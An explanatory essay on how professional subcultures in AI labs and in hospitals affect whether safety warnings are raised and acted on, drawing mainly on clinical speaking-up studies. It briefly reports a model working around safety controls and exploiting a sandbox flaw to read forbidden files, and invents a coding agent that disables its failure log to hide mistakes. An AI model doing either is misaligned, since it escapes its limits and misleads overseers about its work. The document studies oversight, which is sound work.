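# How professional subcultures inside AI labs shape whether safety concerns are raised and acted on

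## Who does what inside an AI developer, and how does a safety concern travel?

Large AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ people from many occupations, including machine-learning researchers, product managers, safety testers, investigators and lawyers. Each occupation has its own training and its own ideas about what could go wrong and what would prove it. A professional subculture is the set of habits, values and standards of evidence that one occupational group shares inside a larger organisation. These subcultures matter for safety because the person who first sees a danger often belongs to a different group from the person who can act on it. Hospitals have long had the same problem, for example between nurses and surgeons, and medical researchers have spent decades measuring what happens when a warning from one profession doesn't get through to another.

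### The groups and their evidence

Much of what outsiders can learn about these groups comes from job postings. These are decent evidence of what managers want from a role, but because they are advertisements, they are weak evidence of how people in the role behave.

Capabilities staff are the researchers and engineers whose work makes models more powerful. *Researcher, Context*, an undated OpenAI job posting, describes the team that trains the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) as the place "where new model capabilities get made". The team's researchers rely on experiments. They state a hypothesis, run the model, analyse the result and decide what goes into the next big training run. They also look for failures, which OpenAI wants them to turn into training data, product fixes or new research. Someone with that job has good reason to see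 an odd behaviour as the next thing to fix, while a safety tester might see it as grounds to wait.

Product staff turn the model into something people use and pay for. The person hired as OpenAI's *Product Manager, Self-Serve Business Growth Lead* will be responsible for targets for winning business customers, keeping them and earning more from them, and will use product analytics, experiments and business data to make their case. According to OpenAI's listing for *Product Manager, Statsig*, teams across the company rely on one shared system, Statsig, to roll out features and measure their impact. A standard method is the A/B test, which gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with the users who keep the old one. A/B tests are very good at detecting what large numbers of users do over a few days, but much worse at detecting harms that are rare or slow, and worse still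 at detecting rare or slow harms that users enjoy.

Safety staff are the researchers, testers and engineers whose work is to find or reduce harm from models. They do not all use the same standard of proof. OpenAI's Preparedness team works on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The person hired for OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* role will count how often safeguards miss harm and how often they block harmless requests. In a posting for a threat modeller on the same team, OpenAI asks for "plausible and convincing" accounts of how people might misuse a model or lose control of it. Many of those events have never happened, so the modeller has no error rate to report and has to persuade colleagues by argument. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the head of the team sets risk thresholds and decides when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted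 release.

Investigators study users. OpenAI's job posting *Technical Abuse Investigator* describes finding people who misuse the company's products, stopping them, and writing up the findings in briefs and escalation summaries for colleagues. For cases of violence and terrorism, OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* requires at least twelve years' experience, ideally in law enforcement, crisis response, social work or a similar field, and mentions "ambiguous signals" and on-call shifts. Investigators work from evidence left by one user, and statistics about the average user are of little help in judging whether that user is about to hurt somebody.

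"Policy" covers at least three jobs. Some policy staff set usage rules. The role in OpenAI's *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager* involves turning a risk such as malware into launch guidance, enforcement standards and escalation paths, using threat intelligence, user feedback and operational data. Other policy staff write rules for the model's own behaviour. The role in OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* sits inside the company's safety organisation and involves deciding how a model should answer questions about topics such as pathogen research, which requires expertise in biology and chemistry. Public affairs staff deal with governments and campaigns, and one duty in OpenAI's *Global Campaigns and Special Projects Manager, Global Affairs* is to spot political and reputational developments early. After reading the same test result, the first group could worry that a rule can't be enforced,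 the second that a boundary is badly drawn, and the third that the company will face a hostile parliamentary hearing.

Legal and security staff review a release but are less directly involved in it. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI Product* describes a lawyer who identifies regulatory, copyright, privacy and other legal risks, reasons from the law, and helps product teams "balance risk-taking with responsible development". OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes an engineer who protects computing clusters, user data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against outside attackers and insiders. Security staff are concerned with weaknesses that an attacker could use. A model can pass both the legal and security reviews and still behave dangerously.

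Similar work can also sit in different parts of an organisation. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness team inside its safety organisation. Anthropic's 2026 job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* lists the Frontier Red Team, a technical group that probes what models can do at their limits, under the Policy organisation. In an announcement that SiliconANGLE (2026) dated to 11 March 2026, Anthropic placed the team in a new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, alongside economists and social scientists. A separate Public Policy team took on relations with governments. Such moves change who a tester reports to, and so who hears a concern first.

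### From training to release

A model goes through several stages before release, and different people supply the evidence at each one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, gives a full account of the sequence. Engineers begin with a base model and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Automated evaluations then test the model on large sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and so on. Experienced model designers also talk with the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations test for dangerous answers, and for the most advanced models they include red teaming, in which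 people attack the model to find its weak points. A small number of users then get the new version in an A/B test, after which someone decides whether to launch it.

Only some of these tests could block a launch, and in May 2025 the safety evaluations among them dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block launches. A tester who found that a model was deceptive would, for the most part, have had no rule tying that finding to the launch decision. In the same document, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

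Other developers follow roughly the same route. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of Claude. Anthropic took snapshots of the model during training, ran most evaluations in-house and used outside testers' findings in its launch decision. It also monitored its own pilot use of the model and caught it working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. An outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for tests, to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and published it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists testing, mitigation, launch review and monitoring after launch, and says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases. The forum is one of several formal safety bodies in the industry.

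All three are companies' own accounts of their procedures. Even by those accounts, whoever makes the final decision has to weigh different kinds of evidence, such as a table of scores, a few testers' impressions, a chart of what users preferred, and perhaps a legal memo. These have no common scale, so the decision-maker has to judge how much each should count, and that judgment presumably depends a lot on their professional background.

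### Six steps from a worry to a change

A safety concern has to get through six steps before it makes anyone safer, and it can fail at any of them. In an invented case, a tester is trying out a coding agent a week before release. In two sessions out of forty, the agent fails at a task and then switches off the log that would have recorded the failure.

1. Someone notices. The tester might check only the finished code and never open the log.
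2. Someone interprets what they noticed as a possible danger. She might take the missing log for an ordinary bug, when it could be a sign that the agent hides its mistakes.
3. Someone speaks. She might decide that two cases are too few to bother people with in launch week, and keep quiet.
4. Someone with the power to act hears. She might write to the product manager, who works with experiments on thousands of users, sees "two in forty" as noise and files it under minor bugs.
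5. Someone makes a decision. The head of the release might understand perfectly well that the agent may be concealing failures, and ship it on time because a large customer is waiting.
6. Something changes. The head might order a fix, and engineers might retrain the agent until the log stays on in those forty tasks, without anyone trying a forty-first.

Speaking up means telling someone with power to act that something may be unsafe. Silence means holding back a concern one has, so the tester is silent if she fails at the third step, but not at the first or second, where she has no concern to hold back. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority or different expertise. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a concern that someone raised and the decision-maker understood. By this definition, the head of the release overrode the concern, but the product manager,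 who never understood it, did not. The tester sees the same result in both cases, because she spoke up and the agent shipped, but the remedies differ. Better communication might have helped with the product manager, where part of the trouble may be jurisdiction, a profession's accepted claim to decide a certain kind of question. It would not have changed the decision of the head of the release, who might even have been right, since some concerns are mistaken and a company that stopped for all of them would never release anything.

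A remedy can work very well on one step and still barely change the outcome, so it matters to know which step fails. Suppose that each of the six steps goes right 80% of the time, independently of the others. About 26% of well-founded concerns (0.8 to the sixth power) would then end in a real change. If a training course made everyone speak up every time, that share would rise only to about 33%. These numbers are made up, and the steps are not really independent, because people who expect nobody to listen tend to stop talking, but the general point still holds.

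### Why medicine

Medicine is a useful comparison because several professions share responsibility for one patient. A nurse sees the patient for hours, a surgeon for minutes and a pharmacist perhaps only on paper, and they differ in training, in what convinces them and in who can overrule whom. Harm in hospitals is also common enough that researchers can compare wards that adopt a remedy with wards that do not. At a 2024 workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), David Bates of Harvard described a study in which one in four hospital inpatients suffered harm, though that figure covers all harm from care, not just harm from unheeded warnings. Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle suggested borrowing from nuclear safety, which is also a good comparison, but reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to count how many a new rule prevented.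 The human problems in medicine also look similar. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed oppressive hierarchies and fear of seeming incompetent or negative as barriers to speaking out. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who had less authority than others on a mixed team and gave up analytical practices they thought important. Both were giving expert opinion, and the National Academies record no measurement of how often either thing happens.

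### Grading the evidence for a remedy

Studies of remedies use very different measures of success. For example, a hospital might run a course to get nurses to challenge surgeons. The weakest evidence that it worked is a change in attitudes, where more nurses agree afterwards that challenging is important. Stated intentions are stronger evidence, with nurses reporting that they would challenge a surgeon who was about to make a mistake. Observed behaviour is better, because someone saw the nurses do it. The receiver's response is better still, meaning that the surgeon stopped and reconsidered. The strongest evidence is a reduction in actual harm, such as fewer deaths or injuries. The first three measures reach no further than the third of the six steps, where someone speaks, and only the last tests the whole chain. The same scale applies to companies. OpenAI's promise to block launches over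 bad behaviour is a stated intention, and actually blocking a launch would be observed behaviour.

Counts of reported incidents are easy to misread. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out at the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for an accident-free record can teach them not to report accidents. A drop in reports may therefore mean fewer incidents or less willingness to report them, and a rise after a speaking-up course may be a good sign.

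The design of a study matters as much as what it measures, and four designs come up again and again:

- In a survey, researchers ask people what they think, intend or remember doing, and count the answers.
- In a simulation, researchers stage a situation, for instance with an actor who plays a surgeon making an error, and record what the participants do.
- In a before-and-after study, researchers measure the same outcome in the same place before and after a change, and so risk crediting the change with anything else that happened in between.
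- In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as wards or hospitals, by lot to adopt the change or carry on as usual, and then compare the two sets.

Researchers randomise whole wards because a new rule about when to call for help cannot easily apply to one nurse and not to the nurse at the next bed. With enough wards, randomisation makes it unlikely that those given the new rule were simply better to begin with. It doesn't make up for a poor choice of outcome, so even a perfectly run trial cannot show whether fewer patients died if it measures only attitudes.

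## Why do clinicians who see danger stay silent?

The tester in the invented case saw a coding agent switch off its log, and might have decided that two sessions were too few to report. Clinicians often make that sort of decision. Niederhauser and Schwappach (2022), in *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, asked staff at five Swiss rehabilitation clinics about the previous four weeks. In that time, 81% had had a specific concern about patient safety. While 83% had raised a concern at least once, 41% had kept one to themselves at least once, and 23% had stayed quiet when they had information that might have prevented an incident. Since 83% and 41% add up to 124%, at least about a quarter of the staff must have done both. A good deal of silence therefore comes from people who also speak up, so it doesn't help much to divide staff into outspoken people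 and quiet ones.

These figures are self-reported. Only 471 of the 1,494 eligible staff replied (32%), just 24 of them doctors, and Niederhauser and Schwappach could not check whether the others had different experiences. Slightly more people reported raising a concern than reported having one, which suggests that some remembered imprecisely or read the questions differently. There is no easy alternative, because an observer on a ward can count the warnings people give but not the ones they withhold. Surveys also miss any concern that someone has since talked themselves out of, and the interviews below suggest that this happens.

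### Silence as a trade-off

Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, interviewed 32 doctors and nurses from seven cancer units in Switzerland. The interviewer avoided terms like "trade-off", but several interviewees brought them up unprompted when they described how they decide whether to say something. They weighed the harm to the patient against what speaking up would cost the patient, the colleague and themselves, and they also asked themselves whether it would make any difference. In a simplified form, a person speaks up when

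(chance that speaking changes anything) × (harm this would prevent) > (cost of speaking).

This sum separates reasons for silence that people tend to lump together as a lack of courage, though nobody on a ward actually does it. A frightened nurse expects to suffer for speaking up. A resigned nurse thinks speaking up has almost no chance of changing anything, and a nurse who trusts the doctor's judgment over her own thinks there is little harm to prevent. A promise that nobody will be punished would help only the frightened nurse.

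The interviewees spoke up much more readily about some dangers than others. They would step in at once if a colleague was about to give the wrong infusion, but they usually let a missed hand disinfection pass. One senior doctor thought that questioning the chief's authority in front of a patient did considerably more harm than one missed disinfection. That may be true in a single case, but if everybody reasons this way every day, nobody mentions hand hygiene, and some patients will get infections that no one can trace to a particular time someone stayed silent. Schwappach and Gehring found it worrying that clinicians believed they could estimate such risks accurately, often in an instant.

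When interviewees talked about preventing harm, they meant harm to a particular patient. None gave the safety of future patients as a reason to speak up, and when an error happened too fast to stop, they rarely raised it afterwards. This pattern is a little discouraging for AI developers, whose safety staff mostly worry about people they will never meet. But people who choose to work on such risks may find distant harm more motivating than cancer nurses do.

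Interviews give a better idea of people's reasoning than questionnaires do, but they depend on people knowing why they acted as they did. Schwappach and Gehring point out that a clinician who says the risk was low may have reached that view later, to justify having kept quiet.

### Futility and fear

When Niederhauser and Schwappach asked what had stopped people from speaking up, the most common answer was that speaking up would be ineffective (38%), ahead of the presence of patients (26%) and the unpredictable reaction of the person concerned (25%). Nurses and therapists named ineffectiveness more often than doctors did. They were also more likely to agree that they sometimes became discouraged because nothing changed after they had spoken up. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), therapists averaged 4.1, nurses 3.8 and doctors 2.0.

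People usually learn this kind of resignation. Several of the cancer staff had raised a problem before, often a colleague's disregard for a safety rule, and had seen no result. One nurse said of a colleague that "you can say it over and over, and it doesn't change". If she is right, her silence is a reasonable response to what happens at the later steps, where someone hears the concern, decides what to do and changes something. Encouraging her to be braver would then be pointless, at least until someone deals with the colleague.

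Nurses in the rehabilitation clinics reported both speaking up and staying silent more often than doctors did. Someone who spends all day with patients and colleagues has more occasions to do both. So a manager can't assume that a group that raises many concerns is comfortable speaking up.

Clinicians who think speaking up is futile also tend to fear it. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review by Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), cites research in which nurses saw raising concerns as high-risk and low-benefit. The fears clinicians describe are mostly about ordinary working life. A third of the cancer staff feared consequences such as an angry response, a damaged relationship or a reputation for being difficult, and 13 of the 32 said they would not approach particular "difficult" colleagues. For *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of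 Speaking up for Patient Safety*, Jeong and Kim (2023) interviewed 12 nurses with experience in patient safety, some of whom said that correcting another person would look like meddling. One, a head nurse who could by then correct doctors, remembered being unable to say anything when she was new.

People also seem to mind not knowing how a colleague will react. Nearly half of the cancer staff brought this up. They found it much easier to speak to someone they knew well than to a surgeon they saw once a year or a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who would soon rotate to another unit. Colleagues who put people off may not realize it. Malik, Azar and colleagues (2024), in *How do cultural elements shape speak-up behavior beyond the patient safety context?*, interviewed 13 staff in a Dutch obstetrics and gynaecology department. Most considered themselves open to feedback and other people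 closed to it, so some of them must have been wrong about themselves or others.

### Who else is in the room

Some clinicians stay silent out of kindness. Twenty of the 32 cancer staff said they held back mainly to avoid exposing or humiliating a colleague in front of patients or co-workers. More than a third worried that correcting a colleague at the bedside would damage the patient's trust, which matters a lot to someone facing months of treatment.

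For *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024) staged the same obstetric emergency 13 times at a teaching hospital in Ontario. Each time, the senior obstetrician secretly followed a script with five lapses, such as asking for a drug that was unsafe for the patient. The residents, nurses, midwives and family doctors in the room very rarely challenged the obstetrician directly. Some went along with the error, and others hinted at their concerns. In interviews, they and their seniors described several ways to hint. A resident can ask a question as if she only wanted to learn. A nurse can read out a worrying heart rate without comment, or get out the pack for a caesarean that nobody has ordered.

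The obstetricians had expected plain challenges and were unsettled to hear so few. They realised only in the discussion afterwards that many of the remarks had been challenges. They then said they preferred hints, because a blunt correction could frighten the patient and make the team look divided. That preference should carry limited weight, because they already knew what the hints had meant. Some participants warned that a tired or distracted senior can miss a hint, and one nurse recalled a case in which the team had missed hers.

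A missed hint is hard to place among the six steps because the nurse believes she has spoken up, while the doctor believes nobody objected. Researchers who count only explicit challenges will call her silent, but she might say in a survey that she spoke up. This alone could explain some of the disagreement between studies about how common silence is. Taylor and colleagues suggest teaching seniors to listen for hints, as well as teaching juniors to be blunt.

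### Doubting one's own reading

A junior clinician who disagrees with a senior one has to consider that the senior may be right. In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) put eight obstetrics residents in Ottawa through a simulation in which an abnormal fetal heart rate called for an urgent caesarean. The supervising doctor, played by a more senior resident following a script, refused to act. "Maybe it's because I'm actually wrong," one resident said later. "I am learning, right?" Cancer staff had similar doubts when the other person had far more experience. Therapists in the rehabilitation clinics were more likely than doctors or nurses to give unclear risk as a reason for holding back.

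This kind of doubt is often reasonable, since experienced doctors are usually right when they disagree with trainees, but it becomes dangerous when it is also convenient. Some of Garber's residents tried to persuade the supervisor, failed, and then lowered their own estimate of the danger. One reasoned that a thirty-minute delay would probably have made no difference. A resident who thinks this way no longer has a concern to report, and she might truthfully answer on a survey a month later that she had not withheld one.

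Training also affects what people see as dangerous. Niederhauser and Schwappach asked clinicians to imagine a senior doctor examining a patient's wounds without gloves or freshly disinfected hands. Nurses and therapists rated the risk of harm above 5 out of 7 on average, while doctors rated it 3.5. The sample included very few doctors, so their average is unreliable, but a nurse who knows that doctors see less danger may well wonder whether she is being fussy.

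### Rank

Nearly all the cancer staff said that hierarchy made it hard to speak up. Taylor and colleagues cite the well-known case of Elaine Bromiley, who died after her surgical team could neither insert a breathing tube nor ventilate her. An independent inquiry found that several team members knew she urgently needed a surgical airway, an opening cut in the neck, but did not say so directly because of their low rank.

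Surveys give a less clear picture. Niederhauser and Schwappach expected managers to report less silence than other staff but found no significant difference. Yet when they asked about the senior doctor without gloves, managers rated their likelihood of speaking up at 5.0 out of 7, while other staff rated theirs at 4.1. This may be because the questions about past behaviour covered colleagues of every rank, and a manager's advantage shows mainly when the offender is senior and the whole team is watching. Niederhauser and Schwappach also suggest that leaders in rehabilitation work closer to patients, or that people who are bothered by rank did not answer the survey. In *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, a survey of 81 trainees, 67% said they would probably speak to a nurse who broke sterile technique, against 57% for an attending (fully qualified)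 radiologist. Rank alone doesn't seem to explain these answers, since only 56% would speak to a resident, who is roughly their equal but can also be awkward to correct.

All of these are people's own statements about what they did or would do. Clinicians' actual behaviour in simulations is worse. In a simulation described in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and colleagues, 2013), a supervisor ordered anaesthesia trainees to transfuse blood into a patient who had refused it under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most trainees complied. Most did not question the order, including when the researchers had set up a team without a hierarchy.

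Residents in the study by Garber and colleagues described different degrees of firmness. The mildest approach was to report the heart rate and let the supervisor draw the conclusion. A firmer one was to present the facts so that the supervisor would come to favour a caesarean, without saying anything as explicit as "this baby might die". The firmest was to say openly that the decision was wrong and start acting on that. One resident would have told the supervisor that the patient was going to theatre, with or without the supervisor's help.

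Residents who only reported the facts often felt they had done their duty, because the decision and the responsibility for it belonged to the supervisor. They held back less out of fear than because of how they saw their job. A safety tester who files an accurate report and considers the matter closed would be doing much the same. The firmer residents talked about the patient as theirs, because they had been with her the whole time. The study by Garber and colleagues had only eight participants and relied on interviews after the event, so it doesn't show how common each approach is.

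### Psychological safety and the behaviour of leaders

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up. The idea goes back to the 1960s. *Do trained nurses feel more psychologically safe?* quotes Amy Edmondson's later definition, a belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk-taking", which also covers acts such as admitting a mistake. Psychological safety reduces the harm people expect from speaking up, but it doesn't directly affect whether speaking up works.

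*Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006), the best-known study of rank and psychological safety in hospitals, surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. In these units, doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists together look after very small or sick babies. Staff rated statements about their unit, such as that its members could bring up problems and tough issues. Doctors felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists, which matches their order of status. But the link between profession and psychological safety was weak (a correlation of about 0.15, where 1 would be perfect), and the gap between professions varied between units.

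Nembhard and Edmondson traced part of this variation to leader inclusiveness, their term for what leaders say and do to invite and appreciate other people's contributions. They had nurses and therapists rate the senior doctors, reasoning that doctors are poor judges of their own inclusiveness. Staff felt psychologically safer in units with more inclusive leaders, and the gap between doctors and everyone else was smaller there. Across the 23 units, differences in inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the differences in average psychological safety.

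This number is impressive, but there are reasons to discount it. Many of the same people rated both their leaders and their own sense of safety, so a generally contented unit would score well on both. Only 46% of the staff replied, and Nembhard and Edmondson worried that those who felt unsafe were the ones who didn't, which would make some units look better than they were. A single survey also can't show whether inclusive leadership or a sense of safety came first, since doctors might find it easier to be inclusive with a confident team. And the survey measured what people believed about speaking up, but didn't count the concerns they raised. *Psychological Safety in Intensive Care Unit Rounding Teams* (Diabes et al., 2021) surveyed staff in 12 intensive care units every day for two weeks. Staff who saw their leaders as more inclusive again felt safer, while those under more job strain felt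 less safe, according to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University. This makes the pattern more believable, but the evidence still comes from surveys.

An experiment avoids some of these problems. *Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and colleagues, 2015) tested 34 trainees in a simulated crisis in which a patient's airway was failing. An actor playing the consultant made clearly wrong decisions and gave each trainee four chances to object. Trainees were randomly assigned a consultant who was either strict and excluding or open and inclusive. The researchers gave higher scores for firmer challenges. The median of the trainees' best scores was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one. If the consultant's manner made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.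 The lowest of the trainees' best scores was 1.0 in the strict group and 2.5 in the open group, which might mean that friendliness helps the most timid trainees, but with 34 people this is a guess. Friedman and colleagues concluded that trainees in general failed to challenge their seniors effectively.

This result may be compatible with the surveys. A nurse in a neonatal unit has had months or years to learn how the senior doctors react, whereas a trainee in a simulation has a few minutes with a pleasant consultant. If psychological safety is a belief that people build up from experience, a few minutes may be too short. Or the surveys may exaggerate how much leaders can achieve by being nice. Both explanations are probably partly true, and a company should not expect much from an executive who opens a launch meeting by inviting objections if the same executive dismissed them last time.

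### When rank helps

Most of the Dutch obstetrics staff whom Malik and colleagues interviewed thought hierarchy was useful when it reflected differences in knowledge and experience and allowed a team to make decisions, as long as people respected each other's roles and felt heard. One resident called a flat organisation nonsense because a gynaecologist with forty years' experience knew far more than she did, but she added that this shouldn't stop her from discussing a decision with that person. Most interviewees had also seen harmful hierarchy, in which seniors ignored or belittled what others said and juniors depended on them for grades and careers.

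There is also a practical argument for having a clear leader. In an emergency somebody has to decide, and a junior with a worry needs to know whom to tell. In *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016), 18 surgical residents described a tension between leaving the final decision to their supervisor and putting their duty to the patient first. A team with no clear leader might avoid that tension, but it might also have nobody with the authority to stop the operation.

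Malik and colleagues' evidence is thin. They interviewed 13 women in one department, chosen by two residents from a working group on speaking up, and gave them a pledge about open communication to discuss. The interviews covered speaking up in general, including about colleagues' behaviour, not just about danger to patients. Still, the neonatal survey fits their view reasonably well. All 23 units had the same professional ranking, but in some, nurses and therapists felt almost as safe as the doctors.

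## Why do warnings fail between one profession and another?

A trainee surgeon who doubts a senior surgeon has had the same kind of training, so the two can argue about the same scan. A nurse and a surgeon may disagree about what counts as a sign of danger and which of them should deal with it. People of equal rank in different professions have these disagreements too, so warnings between professions could still fail in a hospital that had removed most of its hierarchy.

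### Who owns the problem

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave the best-known account of which professions get to deal with which problems. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he argued that professions compete for jurisdiction over problems. He divided professional work into diagnosis (deciding what kind of problem it is), inference (reasoning about what might help) and treatment (acting on the problem).

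Diagnosis matters most for warnings, because whoever names the problem largely decides who handles it. Suppose a patient becomes confused two days after an operation. If the painkillers are the cause, the ward doctor can change the prescription, but if a serious infection is starting, intensive care specialists may need to take over. Similarly, if the invented coding agent switched off its log because of a bug, the problem belongs to engineers, but if the model was hiding its failures, safety staff have a claim to rule on it. The product manager who filed the report under minor bugs decided which profession had jurisdiction, probably without realizing it.

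Professions claim authority over work in law, in public and in the workplace. The law may be clear about who can prescribe a drug, but on a ward at night, who does what depends a lot on who is there and what they are used to doing. Abbott treated nursing as the classic subordinate profession, one that does much of the work while another profession keeps the right to direct it. So when a nurse calls in outside help to report that a patient is getting worse, she also implies that the ward doctor's care isn't enough, and the doctor may respond only to that criticism.

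There is a good case for letting one doctor be in charge of a patient. That doctor knows the history and has to answer for the result, and the patient might get contradictory treatment if any passing specialist could take over. But this arrangement becomes a problem when the doctor uses that authority to dismiss a colleague's warning that the patient is getting worse.

### Over the doctor's head

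Hospitals use early warning scores to reduce disagreement about when to call for help. A nurse measures signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure, pulse and alertness, and abnormal readings add points to the patient's score. Above a certain total, the hospital's protocol requires her to fetch a doctor or summon a rapid response team, which comes to deteriorating patients on the ward. Such thresholds are examples of calling criteria, which are signs fixed in advance that entitle or oblige staff to summon help.

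Healthcare staff often don't follow the protocol for escalating concerns. O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021), in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, cite research on serious adverse events in which staff had followed it strictly only 8% of the time. Such figures may overstate the problem, because some escalations are never recorded. Jones, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, checked charts at a hospital in Perth, Australia, and asked 34 nurses why they had recorded no escalation when the chart called for one. Fifteen had told someone but forgotten to write it down, thirteen had decided not to escalate, and six hadn't realised they should.

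To find out why staff hold back, O'Neill and colleagues gathered interview, focus group and observation studies published between January 2011 and February 2018. They found 18, from seven countries, with 599 participants. Two reviewers separately coded each study's results line by line, then agreed on a set of themes. The most common obstacles were organisational, such as short staffing or unfamiliar protocols, and appeared in 14 papers. Ten papers reported professional boundaries as a reason for not escalating. Two of those ten drew on the same staff at the same two hospitals, so the ten papers cover nine groups of people. These counts show how widespread a problem is, but not how often it stops staff from escalating.

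Some ward doctors felt the patient was theirs to look after, and that junior staff who called the rapid response team had "gone over their head". A nurse at an American hospital remembered doctors shouting at nurses for calling the team to "my patient". She said the doctors had since become more receptive, which suggests that a boundary can shift once people get used to others crossing it.

Some members of the rapid response teams complained instead that ward nurses called them and then "washed their hands" of the patient. A newly qualified doctor in Ireland said much the same about nurses who called him because of a score. So after a single call, the ward doctor may accuse the nurse of taking his patient away, and the team may accuse her of dumping the patient on them. In eight papers, staff described unprofessional behaviour by the team, such as asking whether the call had been necessary,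 and said it put them off calling again.

The lowest-ranked staff also worried about blame. Healthcare assistants described telling a senior colleague that a patient was getting worse, seeing nothing happen, and being blamed when the patient collapsed. In Singapore, enrolled nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, wanted a place on the chart to record that they had told the nurse in charge.

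The score can also help staff raise concerns across these boundaries. In nine of the 18 papers, staff treated it as a "licence to escalate", a reason to call that they didn't have to justify personally. One British nurse explained that a doctor on the phone in the middle of the night may never have met her and can't know how good her judgment is, but the score is clear to both of them. Another nurse, in Australia, admitted using the rapid response team to get round a resident who wasn't doing what the patient needed. Trials of these teams address the separate question of whether such calls save lives.

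O'Neill and colleagues rated their confidence in these findings as moderate to high. But 10 of the 18 studies included only nurses, so the evidence about doctors' views comes from fewer people and is often second-hand. A ward doctor who objects to a call may sometimes have a good reason. For example, patients with chronic lung disease can have abnormal readings even when they are no sicker than usual, so the score triggers repeated alarms and staff learn to ignore it.

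### A worried nurse and a normal chart

A nurse can use the score to justify a warning only when the score is high, and nurses often become worried before that. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies and reduced 170 descriptions of what worries nurses to 37 signs in ten groups. Some signs are close to ordinary measurements, such as slightly faster breathing. Others are harder to record on a chart, such as a patient being unable to get comfortable, having an odd look in the eyes or feeling impending doom.

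In interviews, nurses' reasons for worry included patients saying they felt unwell, patients not looking right, and simply knowing that something was wrong. None of these reasons appeared in the five studies that analysed worried calls to rapid response teams. Nurses may not call for such reasons, or they may call but give a more respectable one, such as low oxygen. Either way, a doctor who learned about nurses' worry only from the records of those calls would get a rather misleading idea of it.

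The nurses in Perth gave some support to both explanations. They believed in intuition but preferred not to rely on it alone when they called. One asked what she was supposed to do with a feeling about a patient, since "you can't say to doctors" that something isn't quite right. Yet one of the five doctors Jones and colleagues interviewed said that if the nurses were concerned, there must be something going on. Five is a small sample, and other doctors may be less sympathetic, but some nurses may be withholding evidence that doctors would accept.

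*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) found that nurses' worry about patients was usually right, which is a reason not to discount it. Nurses in four wards at the Mayo Clinic in the United States scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever it changed, over 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift). A score of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought the patient was actively deteriorating. The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the nurse's score checked the records for each one, and it counted as real if at least two of them agreed. They confirmed 380, or 77%. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time, and the others 79%.

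The same nurses look much less accurate when their worry scores are judged by transfers to intensive care. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer. With a worry score of 3 or 4, the chance was 2.6%, about 17 times as high, and with a score of 4 it was 5.8%, about 38 times as high. Yet even after a score of 4, no transfer followed within a day about 94% of the time. Transfers are rare, so even a very good warning sign will usually be followed by something less serious, and many patients need a doctor without needing intensive care. A nurse who asks whether the patient needed attention will therefore have good evidence that her worry is reliable, while an intensive care doctor who asks whether the patient needed a bed there will have good evidence that it is mostly noise.

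Romero-Brufau and colleagues expected doctors on the review panel to be more sceptical than nurses, but the two dissented from the confirmed cases almost equally often (33 times for the doctor and 32 for the nurse). Given the same records and plenty of time, the two professions reached much the same view, which suggests that they disagree on the ward partly because they have seen different things. However, the reviewers were judging completed cases, which is easier than answering a phone call during a busy shift.

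A smaller study, *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024), compared nurses' intuition with the National Early Warning Score, which is based on vital signs. Nurses at a Belgian hospital rated nine signs, such as restlessness and a staring gaze, in 313 patients. Within a day, ten of the patients died, needed an emergency call or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The nurses' scale had flagged nine of the ten, and the vital-sign score had flagged three. About seven in ten alarms were false with either method (22 of 31 for the nurses' scale and 8 of 11 for the vital-sign score).

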